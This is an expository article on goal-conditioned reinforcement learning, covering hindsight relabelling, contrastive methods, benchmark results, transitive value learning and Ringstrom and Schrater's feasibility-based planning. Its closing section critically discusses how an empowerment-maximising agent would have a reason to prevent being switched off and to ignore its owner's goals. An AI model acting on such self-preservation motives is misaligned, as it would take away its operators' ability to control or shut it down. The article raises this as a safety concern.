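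## How agents learn to reach goals without a designed reward

An agent that stores its predictions separately can act on a new reward function quickly, but someone still has to write that function. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning requires only a goal instead, such as a position in a maze or an arrangement of cubes. Unlike Ringstrom's planners, the agent learns from experience how to reach that goal.

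### What the agent maximises

A goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) picks an action based on the current state s and the goal g. The usual objective is the discounted probability of being in the goal state:

(1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = g)

The formula gives the probability that the agent is at the goal when a clock stops, if the clock has a 1 − γ chance of stopping at each step. If the corridor robot can also stand still, the goal is cell 8 and the discount γ is 0.9, the best policy from cell 5 walks right for three steps and then stays. This scores 0.1 × (0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + …) = 0.9³ = 0.73. A robot that passed through cell 8 once and left for good would score only 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.07. A common variant ends the episode on arrival and scores it as γ raised to the number of steps, which also gives 0.73.

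Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this probability is also a discounted return, where the reward is 1 − γ times the chance of reaching the goal at the next step. A reward therefore still appears in the mathematics, though whether that makes the goal itself a reward is a separate question. In this literature, "without reward" means that nobody writes a reward function for the task, because one formula covers every goal.

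People still supply the goals, and they usually decide which parts of the state matter and how close the agent must get. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, gave a robot arm target positions for a box and counted any position within 7 centimetres of the target as a success. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a known rule that extracts the relevant coordinates from the state, such as the robot's position in a maze.

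### Values that take a goal as input

The idea of one learner for many goals goes back to Kaelbling in 1993. In 2015, Schaul and colleagues trained a single neural network to estimate values for any combination of state and goal, and called it a universal value function approximator. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains that one part of the network turns the state and action into a list of numbers, another does the same for the goal, and a last part combines the two lists into a value.

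For the nine-cell corridor, a table of such values needs 9 × 2 × 9 = 162 entries, one for each combination of cell, action and goal. A network can instead learn the pattern behind the entries, which is to step towards the goal, and apply it to pairs of cell and goal that were not in its training data.

Training uses ordinary Bellman updates with the goal held fixed. After action a takes the agent from s to s′, the estimate Q(s, a, g) moves towards γ if s′ is the goal g, and otherwise towards γ times the highest estimate for any action in s′ with the same goal.

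An agent without a designed reward has to reach some goals by accident before it can learn anything. *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that training on randomly chosen goals works only if the reward signal is dense enough. If the signal only marks success, an agent that always fails receives the same reward at every step.

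### Learning from a failed attempt

Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrated the problem with a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has to turn a random starting pattern into a random target pattern. It receives a reward of −1 for every step on which it has not reached the target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent that starts out flipping bits at random will almost never reach the target.

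Their solution, hindsight relabelling, is to store each attempt a second time as if the agent had been aiming for the place where it ended up. For example, take four bits, a start of 0000, a goal of 1111 and an attempt that ends at 0011:

| Step | Pattern before | Action | Pattern after | Reward for goal 1111 | Reward for goal 0011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | flip bit 1 | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
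| 2 | 1000 | flip bit 3 | 1010 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1010 | flip bit 1 | 0010 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0010 | flip bit 4 | 0011 | −1 | 0 |

Every step of the attempt fails under the original goal, but the relabelled attempt contains a success, and its last row shows that flipping bit 4 turns 0010 into 0011. Bellman updates can then pass this information back to earlier patterns. If another attempt went from 0000 to 0010 in one step, the agent can also learn from these updates that the two flips of bit 1 were unnecessary. The relabelling is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the agent takes but not what they lead to, so flipping bit 4 would have had the same effect under any goal.

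Without relabelling, Q-learning with a neural network solved the puzzle for up to 13 bits. With relabelling it solved it for up to 50.

The main experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, or pick up a box and hold it in the air. The agent solved all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. Relabelling each step with several goals worked better than using one, and the best goals were states the agent reached later in the same episode. Relabelling helped even when the real goal was the same in every episode.

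Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried the usual remedy, a shaped reward based on the distance between the box and its target. The agent failed on all three tasks with every version of this reward, with or without relabelling. They suggest that the shaped reward differed too much from the actual test of success. It also penalized clumsy pushes, so some agents learned to leave the box alone. This supports the complaint about hand-made rewards, although the rewards tested were simple ones, not the potential-based kind with a guarantee.

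### When relabelling mistakes luck for skill

Relabelling has a weakness when actions have random outcomes. Suppose an agent on the ground floor has to get upstairs. The stairs take two steps and always work. A faulty lift takes one step, but it reaches the upper floor with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the agent in the basement permanently. With a discount of 0.9, the value of taking the stairs is 0.9² = 0.81, and the value of taking the lift is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

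If a learner gets 1,000 recorded trips by each route, each labelled with the floor where it ended, the label "upstairs" goes to all 1,000 trips by stairs and to the 100 lucky trips by lift. Each of those lift trips took one step, so a learner that averages over them values the lift at 0.9 and prefers it to the stairs. The other 900 lift trips are labelled "basement", so they don't lower the lift's value as a way upstairs.

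The severity of this problem depends on what else the learner stores. The method of Andrychowicz and colleagues also keeps every attempt under its original goal. If the agent was trying to go upstairs on all 1,000 lift trips, the records for that goal would contain 900 failures, 100 successes and 100 relabelled copies of those successes. The estimated chance of success would be 200/1,100, or 18 per cent, which is too high but still low enough for the agent to choose the stairs. If the agent had taken the lift while pursuing other goals, only the trips that happened to end upstairs would be labelled "upstairs", so the records for that goal would contain no failures.

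*ARCHER* (2018) relates this to hindsight bias in people, who tend to overrate how likely an outcome was once they know that it happened.

### Copying what led to the goal

Some methods don't learn values at all. Goal-conditioned imitation relabels the recorded trips with goals the agent went on to reach, then trains the policy to predict the agent's action from the state and the goal. This is ordinary supervised learning, with no Bellman updates. *Effect-Driven Skill Abstractions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a variant of it as one of its base methods.

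An agent that learns by imitation also copies the unnecessary steps in its records, such as the two wasted flips of bit 1 in the bit example. It can also learn to prefer an unreliable action that reached the goal often only because it was tried often. If the records contained 50 lift trips for every trip by stairs, five out of every six trips labelled "upstairs" would be lift trips. The agent would then take the lift five times out of six and get upstairs only a quarter of the time.

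Imitation also struggles when no single recorded walk covers the whole route. Suppose some recorded walks in the corridor go from cell 1 to cell 5 and others go from cell 5 to cell 9. An imitator asked to go from cell 1 to cell 9 has no example to copy, because no walk through cell 1 reached cell 9. Q-learning can join the two halves, which researchers call stitching. It learns the value of being in cell 5 when the goal is cell 9 from the second set of walks, then passes that value back to cell 1 along the first set.

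A neural network may still output the correct action, because the agent in its training data reached every goal on the right by stepping right. In a maze where the route first leads away from the goal, stepping toward the goal would send the agent into a wall.

### Telling true futures from random ones

Contrastive reinforcement learning, which Eysenbach and colleagues introduced under that name in 2022, estimates the discounted probability of reaching a goal without Bellman updates and without treating every relabelled episode as a success. It trains a classifier on pairs, each made up of a state and action (s, a) from the agent's records and a candidate future state g. In half of the pairs, g is a state the agent reached later in the same episode, chosen by moving forward one step at a time and stopping with probability 1 − γ at each step. In the other half, g is drawn at random from the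 records. The classifier learns to tell the two kinds of pairs apart.

To see what it learns, fix s, a and g. The candidate g turns up as a true future with frequency p(g | s, a) and as a random state with frequency p(g). If the classifier gives a probability c that the pair is true, its average score for this combination is

p(g | s, a) log c + p(g) log(1 − c)

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives p(g | s, a)/c = p(g)/(1 − c), or

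c/(1 − c) = p(g | s, a)/p(g)

The network's raw output f is the logarithm of the odds on the left, so for a perfectly trained classifier

f(s, a, g) = log p(g | s, a) − log p(g)

Suppose cell 8 makes up 30 per cent of the true futures after stepping right from cell 6, 5 per cent after stepping left, and 10 per cent of the random states. For stepping right, the best value of c is 30/(30 + 10) = 0.75, so f = log 3 = 1.10. For stepping left, it is 5/(5 + 10) = 0.33, so f = log 0.5 = −0.69. The term log p(g) is the same for both actions, so the agent can ignore it and pick the action with the higher f. The forward-backward representation learns the same kind of ratio.

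This classifier scores the faulty lift below the stairs. If we count only where each of the 2,000 trips ended, "upstairs" follows the lift 10 per cent of the time and the stairs every time, and it makes up 55 per cent of all endings. That gives f = log(0.1/0.55) = −1.70 for the lift and log(1/0.55) = 0.60 for the stairs. The 900 trips to the basement now lower the lift's score, because they make up the other 90 per cent of its endings.

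In the full algorithm, f is the product of two learned lists of numbers, one for the state and action and one for the goal. The agent alternates between training the classifier, training a policy to choose actions with a high f, and collecting new experience. Later versions, such as the one in *Direction-Conditioned Policies*, train the network to identify the right match in a batch of candidates instead of classifying one pair at a time.

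p(g | s, a) describes what the agent did while collecting the data, often on the way to other goals, rather than how likely it is to reach g when it tries to. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the new policy is nearly as good as the old one or better, but only if the algorithm discards episodes that would have been much more or less likely if the agent had been pursuing the goal it actually reached. This filter could make results worse in practice, so they left it out of their main experiments. The classifier is also trained only on journeys that were actually made, so it has the same trouble as imitation with the two halves of the corridor.

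In the 2022 experiments, the hardest robot-arm task was moving an object from one bin to another. Contrastive learning was the only method to solve it when given the state directly. With camera images, it succeeded less than half the time, but the rival methods made no progress. A second test used recorded behaviour from a simulated ant in mazes. In the two tasks with the largest maze, contrastive learning combined with some imitation reached the goal 49 and 54 per cent of the time, compared with 32 and 37 per cent for pure imitation.

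### Comparing the methods on one benchmark

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark designed to test these strengths and weaknesses separately. It has 85 sets of recorded behaviour from simulated mazes, robot arms and a drawing program. An agent learns from the records without acting in the environment, then tries to reach five given goals, each from a given starting state. Goals are complete states, so nobody has to decide which features matter.

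For the mazes, one set of records comes from a controller that walked to one random goal after another. Another contains only short walks of up to four maze cells, and the agent may have to join as many as eight of them. A further maze contains teleporters that send the agent to one of three exits at random, and one of these is a dead end. These are some of the success rates, in per cent:

| Task | Imitation | Q-learning | Quasimetric | Contrastive | Hierarchical |
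|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze, long walks | 24 | 34 | 75 | 83 | 91 |
| Ant, large maze, short walks | 3 | 7 | 18 | 11 | 67 |
| Ant, maze with teleporters, long walks | 26 | 35 | 35 | 53 | 42 |
| Ant, giant maze, long walks | 0 | 0 | 14 | 16 | 65 |
| Ant, giant maze, short walks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Arm, arrange two cubes | 1 | 40 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Arm, nine-button puzzle | 2 | 95 | 1 | 3 | 12 |

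The quasimetric method learns a distance between states that can depend on the direction of travel. The hierarchical method learns values with Bellman-style updates and derives two policies from those values, one that picks subgoals and one that reaches them.

Most methods did far worse when they had to join short walks, and contrastive learning fell from 83 to 11 per cent. The effect on imitation was less consistent. In a medium-sized maze, imitation scored 45 per cent with short walks and 29 per cent with long ones, so it tends to have trouble joining records but doesn't always.

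The teleporters lowered scores, as the lift example would lead us to expect. The teleporter maze is the same size as the large maze, but the quasimetric method's score was 35 per cent there, down from 75 per cent in the large maze. With a simple moving point in place of the ant, its score fell from 86 to 4 per cent. Park and colleagues explain that this method and the hierarchical one assume an environment without chance, so they are too optimistic when outcomes are partly random. Contrastive learning makes no such assumption, and it did best with the ant in the teleporter maze.

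Agents still rarely or never reached goals that were far from anything in the records. In the giant maze with short walks, the best method succeeded 2 per cent of the time. With four cubes instead of two, every method scored zero.

Replacing a designed reward with a goal did not settle which learning method is best, because no method did best on every task. Q-learning, which relies entirely on Bellman updates, did far better than the other methods on the cube tasks and the puzzle.

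### A single hard goal, and very deep networks

When the agent can act for itself, it has to collect its own training data. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) reports that contrastive learning can work without practising on easier goals first, which would be the natural approach. In one task, a robot arm had to move a block from one bin to another. It saw a single picture of the finished state and practised only for that goal, with no reward or demonstrations.

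The arm learned to move its hand, then to push the block, then to close the gripper and pick the block up, before it had ever reached the goal. Once it could do so reliably, it explored less. The paper says the method seems like it should explore terribly, and that no clear theory explains why it works.

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, asked whether contrastive learning also benefits from larger networks. Networks in reinforcement learning usually have two to five layers. Wang and colleagues used up to 64 in their main experiments and up to 1,024 in a few others. The score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spends near its goal:

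| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, push an object (easy) | 308 | 762 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

Performance often improved in jumps as the networks got deeper. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the target, and with 16, it walked upright. With 256 layers, it learned to vault over a wall in the U-shaped maze.

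A map of the learned values suggests one reason for the improvement. In a maze where the ant must first walk away from its goal, the 4-layer network gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between, while the 64-layer network's values followed the path around the wall. The 4-layer network had in effect learned a bad proxy for the distance to the goal without anyone having written one.

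Deeper networks were also better at combining short journeys into longer ones. Wang and colleagues trained the ant only on starts and goals up to 3 units apart, then tested it on distances up to 6. With 4 layers it passed only the easiest test, at 4 units, while with 64 it sometimes reached the goal 6 units away.

However, depth did not make up for missing data. In another experiment, one network collected all the experience while a deep and a shallow network learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow and explored little. A network can't estimate how to reach a region the collector never visited, because p(g | s, a) and p(g) are both zero in the data and their ratio is undefined.

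The improvement also depended on the learning method. Three methods based on TD learning, two of them with hindsight relabelling, gained nothing from more than four layers. Contrastive learning with deep networks outperformed all the other methods on eight of ten tasks. On the other two, both humanoid mazes, a TD method learned faster at first but ended with about the same performance. The deep networks were also slower to train, taking 11 hours instead of 1.5 on the basic humanoid task. With fixed datasets from OGBench, going from 4 to 64 layers made results much worse in two of three tests.

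### Building long journeys from short ones

Goals have a structure that general rewards lack, and Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, used it to attack the build-up of errors over long distances. If no route is random, the shortest route from s to g is never longer than the shortest route that goes through some midpoint w:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

By the triangle inequality, the shortest route from s to g is no longer than any route through a midpoint w. If V = γᵈ, where d is the shortest distance, adding distances corresponds to multiplying values, so V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) × V(w, g), with equality if w lies on a shortest route. The learner can therefore update V(s, g) to the largest product it finds over all midpoints.

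In the corridor, values start at 0.9 for journeys between neighbouring cells and 0 for all longer journeys. The first sweep finds the correct values for journeys of two steps, the second for up to four and the third for up to eight, which covers the walk from cell 1 to cell 9. Ordinary Bellman updates extend the correct values by one step per sweep, so they would need seven sweeps. For a journey of 4,096 steps, this method needs 12 sweeps and ordinary updates need 4,095, so errors have far fewer chances to accumulate.

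The idea is old, but earlier versions worked only in very simple environments unless they added a planner. A neural network will overestimate the values of some of the many possible midpoints by chance, and choosing the largest product selects exactly those midpoints. Park and colleagues reduced this problem by using only midpoints from the same recorded journey and replacing the maximum with a softer version. Using random midpoints instead made the results substantially worse.

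They compared it with one-step TD learning and with a "Monte Carlo" method that simply learns how many steps each recorded journey took. The tasks came from the group's earlier work on long horizons. The success rates in per cent were:

| Task | One-step TD | Monte Carlo | Transitive RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, giant maze | 3 | 79 | 79 |
| Arm, 20-button puzzle | 19 | 47 | 97 |
| Arm, 24-button puzzle | 13 | 37 | 51 |

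Combining short journeys was no better than learning from whole ones in the giant maze, but it was clearly better in the puzzles. No method ever solved the hardest arrangement of the 24 buttons. TD learning over many steps could match these results, but only after Park and colleagues tuned the number of steps for each task. On ten ordinary OGBench environments, Transitive RL narrowly had the best average.

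This is good evidence that goals can reduce one part of the slowness described in the second premise, the part that comes from the long chain of updates. Park and colleagues leave open whether the method extends to general rewards and how to remove its bias in environments that involve chance, where it would overrate the lift.

Its update rule also works badly when a route closes. Suppose someone blocks the passage between cells 7 and 8 after the corridor agent has learned its table. The true value of going from 7 to 8 is now 0. But the rule also allows cell 7 itself as the midpoint, which gives V(7, 7) × V(7, 8) = 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, so the old value never falls, however many sweeps the agent makes. Ordinary Bellman updates would shrink it by 10 per cent per sweep. The proof that the rule finds the right values assumes that the table's values start at zero or below, so the agent would have to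 reset its table after every closure.

Several papers from 2026 continue this line of work. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* keeps a pool of states the agent has visited, uses the contrastive network to select one in the direction of the goal, and steers the agent towards it. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* also uses subgoals, in training the critic. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* internally divides the goal space into a finite set and compares its agent with others in ant mazes.

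Much of this work assumes that a better representation of which states an agent can reach from where improves control. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) argues that earlier comparisons changed both the representation and the way of learning it at the same time, so they can't show which change made the difference.

### New goals or new dynamics

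The third premise is that goal-conditioned agents avoid the problems that rewards have in a changed environment, but almost none of these experiments changed the environment. OGBench and Transitive RL tested agents on particular start-goal pairs in the same maze or puzzle that the records came from. Wang and colleagues held back the longer journeys but left the walls in place. These experiments test new goals under old dynamics, so they are comparable to a payoff change. An agent that has learned to reach every cell can go to a different one as soon as it is given that goal.

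The exception is a small test by Andrychowicz and colleagues, who moved their pick-and-place policy from the simulator to a physical robot without further training. It succeeded in two of five trials. In the simulator, the agent had always received the box's exact position, and the policy failed when the position estimated from camera images was slightly wrong. After retraining in the simulator with random errors of about a centimetre, it succeeded in all five trials. The dynamics also changed somewhat, because a real arm does not move exactly like a simulated one, but the failure and the fix both concerned the estimate of the box's position.

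Relabelling could also cause problems when the dynamics change. It is valid because the goal has no effect on what actions lead to, but this only justifies reusing old records for a new goal, not under new dynamics. If someone blocks the corridor between cells 7 and 8, every old record of a robot walking from 7 to 8 no longer shows what would happen. An agent that keeps relabelling those records will keep learning that the way to cell 9 leads through the blocked corridor, much as DreamerV2 kept expecting a reward of 4 from its old experience. To avoid this, the agent would have to discard the outdated records or learn to tell from recent experience which dynamics it faces, like the reward-based agents in the previous sections.

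## Planning by the chance of reaching a goal

The goal-conditioned agents in the previous section learn from records of their own attempts, and those records go out of date when a passage closes. Ringstrom and Schrater propose an agent that starts with a model of the dynamics and uses it to calculate its chance of reaching each goal, so it doesn't need such records.

### The feasibility equation

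Instead of a reward function, the designer supplies two functions of the state x and the action a. The goal function f_g(x, a) gives the probability that the agent achieves the goal at that point. The constraint function f_c(x, a) gives the probability that it doesn't violate a constraint, so 1 means safe ground and 0 means certain failure. Two further functions follow from these:

f₁ = f_g × f_c

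f₂ = (1 − f_g) × f_c

The achievement function f₁ is the probability that the agent achieves the goal without violating a constraint, which ends the task in success. The continuation function f₂ is the probability that the agent neither achieves the goal nor violates a constraint, so the task continues. The remaining probability, 1 − f_c, is the chance of failure.

Write κ(x) for the best chance of eventually succeeding from x, which is the agent's feasibility there. It satisfies

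κ(x) = max over a of [ f₁(x, a) + f₂(x, a) Σ P(x′ | x, a) κ(x′) ]

The agent can reach the goal by succeeding now, or by carrying on and succeeding later. The equation for its chance of success has the same form as the Bellman optimality equation, but uses probabilities instead of rewards and has no discount. Whether it can be rewritten as a reward equation is a separate question. The agent solves it by starting with a table of zeros and updating the table in repeated sweeps.

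Suppose the corridor robot's goal is the right exit, cell 10, so f_g is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Leaving by the wrong exit counts as a failure, so f_c is 0 in cell 0. A loose floorboard in cell 7 breaks under the robot one time in ten, so f_c is 0.9 there. In all the other cells, f_c is 1. The sweeps then give a feasibility of 1 in cells 8 and 9. They give 0.9 in cells 1 to 7, because a robot that starts there has to get past the floorboard.

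The robot can't always choose a direction by feasibility alone. In cell 5, stepping left leads to cell 4, where the chance of success is also 0.9, so both directions are equally good by this measure. A robot that chose between them at random could wander for a long time. Ringstrom and Schrater therefore have the agent choose, among the actions with the highest feasibility, the one with the shortest expected time to success. From cell 5, the robot would arrive after five steps if it first stepped right and after seven if it first stepped left, so it goes right.

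However, time matters only when routes are equally likely to succeed, so a route that succeeds with probability 0.999 in five steps ranks below one that is certain to succeed but takes 5,000. Ringstrom and Schrater acknowledge that their equations encourage overly cautious policies, and they are still working on a way to adjust the agent's attitude to risk.

### A record of how each policy ends

The agent also stores where and when its policy will end. Write η⁺(x_f, t | x) for the probability that a policy starting in x succeeds in state x_f after exactly t steps. For t = 0, this is f₁ in the starting state. For later times, the agent computes it from the records of the next states, where a is the policy's action in x:

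η⁺(x_f, t | x) = f₂(x, a) Σ P(x′ | x, a) η⁺(x_f, t − 1 | x′)

A second record, η⁻, does the same for failures, starting from 1 − f_c instead of f₁. If the goal is out of reach from x, the policy stops there immediately, which counts as a failure. Every run therefore ends in success or failure, and the two records sum to 1. Ringstrom and Schrater call the combination a state-time option kernel. An option is a policy with a rule for when to stop, and a kernel is a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

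The corridor has one kernel for each exit. For a robot that starts in cell 5, they contain:

| Heading for | Ends in | After | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right exit | Cell 10 | 5 steps | success | 0.9 |
| Right exit | Cell 7 | 2 steps | failure | 0.1 |
| Left exit | Cell 0 | 5 steps | success | 1 |

The kernel shows directly that the robot might fall through the floor, and where, provided the model is right about the floorboard. Someone checking the plan before the robot sets off could not learn this from a single value.

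A reward-maximising agent could make a similar record. Ringstrom and Schrater explain that it could find the best policy for each reward, then run that policy forward through the model to see when it first reaches a rewarded or penalised state. They object that this takes two computations per policy, and that the value function has no further use once the record exists. They add that the record won't sum to 1 if the policy might never reach such a state. So values do discard information, as originally argued, but an agent with a model can recover it without giving up its reward function.

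### Joining two kernels

To carry out a longer plan, the agent follows one policy until it ends and then starts another. The kernel for the whole plan comes from the kernels for its parts:

η₁₂(z, t | x) = Σ over y, s of η₂(z, t − s | y) × η₁(y, s | x)

The first policy ends in state y after s steps, and the second gets from y to z in the remaining t − s steps. The sum covers every possible handover.

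For example, suppose a robot in cell 5 has to pick up a parcel in cell 3 and take it to the right exit. The floorboard has been repaired, but the motors sometimes stall. The walk to the parcel takes two steps with probability 0.8 and three with probability 0.2. The walk from there to the exit takes seven steps with probability 0.9 and eight with probability 0.1. The whole trip then takes nine steps with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, ten with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and eleven with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

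The successor representation can't be joined in this way. It adds up discounted visits along the whole route, so it doesn't give the probability of ending in a particular state at a particular time.

### Keeping track of thirst

Timing matters because other things change while the agent walks. Suppose the robot needs water, its level drops by 1 on every step, and it dies at 0. Ringstrom and Schrater prove that under certain conditions the agent doesn't need a table for every combination of cell and water level, because it can keep the two apart:

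η(x_f, y_f, t | x, y) = η(x_f, t | x) × ρ(y_f | y, t)

Here y is the water level, and ρ predicts its value after t steps. The first factor needs to cover only the corridor, and the second only the water.

With no stalls and a water level of 4, a robot in cell 5 can't reach the right exit, because the kernel gives an arrival time of five steps and the water runs out after four. Suppose it can refill its tank to 8 in cell 3. It gets there in two steps with a level of 2, refills, and walks seven steps to the exit, arriving with a level of 1. The robot finds this plan by combining two kernels for the corridor with one rule about water, so it doesn't have to solve the corridor and water problem as a whole.

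The main condition is that nothing else affects the water level along the way. To ensure this, the agent pursues one goal at a time and treats the others as constraints, so a policy for reaching the exit may pass through cell 3 but may not drink there. The simple product above also assumes that the robot doesn't die before it arrives. A more general version includes the chance that thirst or some other event interrupts the policy.

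If conditions vary from place to place, the agent divides the world into regions. In one demonstration, the direct route to the goal crosses a hot region and is too long for the agent to take without overheating. The agent detours into a cold region to cool down, then re-enters the hot region closer to the goal before it freezes.

### Searching for a plan

The agent still has to choose which goals to pursue and in what order. It uses a tree search, which tries out sequences of policies in the model and drops those that can't succeed. To find dead ends early, it solves parts of the task separately. In the honey badger's world, for example, the badger must take the key before the honey and flowers, because the smell of either would wake the bear guarding the key. If the badger has already picked up the honey, the plan will fail whatever the badger's position or the water level, so the search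 can drop it immediately.

Ringstrom and Schrater prove that the search finds an optimal plan if outcomes are certain and the agent has a policy for every state and final action. It needs fewer policies if the goals concern only things that don't change by themselves, such as which items the agent is carrying.

The number of sequences can still be very large. In another of their examples, an agent earns a dollar each time it picks up passengers at two hotels and takes them to the airport. It needs ten dollars to get into a club. Earning that much takes 30 choices among three policies, so there are 3³⁰ possible sequences, or about 206 trillion. If the agent stores a complete taxi trip as a fourth action, it needs only ten choices, and the number of sequences falls to 4¹⁰, or about a million. Searching over complete trips alone would leave only one sequence, but in other problems, restricting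 the search to stored routines might miss the solution. Ringstrom and Schrater accept that the search can take exponential time. Their method replaces an impossibly large table with a search that is often very large, which is an improvement mainly when the agent can rule out most sequences early or already knows a useful routine.

### When an exit loses its worth

When the reward at the left exit drops from 4 to 1, both kernels stay correct, because neither contains rewards. The agent only has to compare the exits again, and in cell 5 it turns right.

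This comparison uses rewards, which Ringstrom and Schrater allow for weighing tasks by importance. Without rewards, the equivalent would be changing what an exit is for. If someone moves the charging station from the left exit to the right, a robot that needs to charge can immediately use the other kernel. The 2025 paper makes this easy by keeping the label "charging station" separate from the location.

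The idea goes back to *Jump Operator Planning* (Ringstrom, Hasanbeig and Abate, 2020), which computes one shortest-path policy for each goal location. The agent can reuse these policies for new tasks, even if the subgoals and their order change.

In the corridor, this is no faster than successor features with a stored policy for each exit, which also need only one new comparison. Both methods are fast because they use work done in advance. If the robot has to clean cell 3 and has no kernel for that cell, it must run new sweeps.

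### When a wall blocks the corridor

If we block the passage between cells 7 and 8, as before, the right exit becomes unreachable from cells 1 to 7, so their feasibility for that goal should drop from 1 to 0.

It doesn't, however many sweeps the agent makes. In cell 7, the robot can step left to cell 6, where the old table has a feasibility of 1, or push against the wall and stay in cell 7, where the table also has 1. The maximum is therefore still 1. Cell 6 stays at 1 because of cells 5 and 7, and so on down the corridor. The same thing happens to the left exit's kernel on the other side of the wall:

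| | Cells 1 to 7 | Cells 8 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Right exit, old table after any number of sweeps | 1 | 1 |
| Right exit, true chance | 0 | 1 |
| Left exit, old table after any number of sweeps | 1 | 1 |
| Left exit, true chance | 1 | 0 |

The feasibility equation has no discount to shrink old values, so more than one table can satisfy it. Ringstrom and Schrater point out in an appendix that non-zero starting values may never disappear in parts of the world with no route to the goal. They therefore require the table to start from zero.

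The predicted arrival time does change in response to the wall. In cell 7, it rises from three steps to four after one sweep and keeps rising by one per sweep. An agent could treat this as a warning that it can no longer reach the goal. But an agent that relied on feasibility alone would keep treating the blocked route as open, and the tie-break would at first make it push against the wall.

Starting again from zero solves the problem. For the right exit, the first sweep gives cell 10 a feasibility of 1, the second does the same for cell 9 and the third for cell 8. The table is then correct, and further sweeps don't change it. The table for the left exit takes eight sweeps. This is quick, but the same remedy, with the same kind of sweep, also helped the reward-based agent when its exit lost its reward. A chance of breaking down would also help. If f_c were 0.99 everywhere, the old values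 would shrink by 1 per cent per sweep, as they would with a discount of 0.99, and would take 69 sweeps to halve.

Ringstrom and Schrater handle closures that the designer expects by giving the model several modes, such as "door open" and "door closed", and computing separate kernels for each. A corridor with two exits and one door needs four kernels, and a robot that finds the door shut can switch to the "door closed" pair without new sweeps. The number of modes doubles with each door that can open and close independently, so ten doors would require 1,024 modes.

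Their claim that the agent can reuse whatever other changes leave unaffected holds for the robot's water supply, since a wall in the corridor doesn't alter how fast the water runs out. But the wall makes both corridor kernels wrong. Separating the parts limits how far a change spreads, but the agent still has to do Bellman updates within the affected part.

### Choosing goals by empowerment

An agent that can calculate its chance of reaching any goal still needs a reason to pursue one rather than another. Ringstrom and Schrater acknowledge that moving from rewards to tasks "appears to trade one quandary for another", because someone now has to explain where the goals come from. Their answer is empowerment. For sequences of n actions it is

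E_n(x) = max over p(aⁿ) of I(A_n; X_n | x)

Here p(aⁿ) is the probability distribution from which the action sequence is drawn, A_n is the sequence chosen and X_n is the agent's final state. The mutual information I measures, in bits, how much can be learned about the actions from the final state. If the outcomes of actions are certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach.

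An agent with two buttons that open different doors has 1 bit of empowerment. If each button opens one of the doors at random, the agent has 0 bits, because its choice of button makes no difference. A dead agent also has 0 bits, because it has only one possible future.

The number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length, so an agent that counts single steps can only look a short way ahead. Ringstrom and Schrater instead use their kernels to count complete policies. The agent can then rank plans by how much each one increases its empowerment, a quantity the researchers call valence.

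In their example, a key opens a door. Without the key, the agent can perform only one task, so its empowerment is 0. If the agent looks three single steps ahead, the key increases its empowerment only when it is near the door. If it looks ahead by complete policies instead, the key increases its empowerment anywhere on the map. This gives the agent a reason to fetch the key even without a reward for doing so. Ringstrom's 2022 paper applies the same principle to self-preservation, since an agent that avoids losing empowerment will avoid states such as dying of thirst.

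### Is empowerment another thing to maximise?

One objection is that the agent still ranks its plans by one number and picks the highest. Ringstrom and Schrater reply that the agent calculates empowerment from its own model rather than receiving it from outside, and that the result changes as the model grows. This does distinguish empowerment from a reward signal, but only in where the number comes from. It doesn't show that maximising the number leads to behaviour a designer would want.

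The corridor robot is a simple example of the problem. With both exits open, it has a choice of two outcomes, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Once it leaves by either exit, the episode ends and its empowerment is 0. A robot that chose by empowerment alone would stay in the corridor forever, even if its owner wanted it to leave by one of the exits.

Empowerment also counts outcomes without regard to their importance. A lamp that the robot could set to any of eight colours would alone provide 3 bits of empowerment, more than the choice between two exits. The designer could leave the lamp's colour out of the model, but would then be deciding what matters, as the author of a reward function does.

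The preference for keeping options open is a further concern in an agent that people need to control. Someone who can switch the agent off can reduce its empowerment to zero, so the agent has a reason to prevent being switched off. Ringstrom presents the pursuit of freedom and the avoidance of death as achievements of the design, and they may be for a model of animal motivation, but a warehouse robot with the same motives would need other limits. The designer could supply the robot's goals directly and leave empowerment out, but would then have to say where those goals come from.

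### What the agents have done so far

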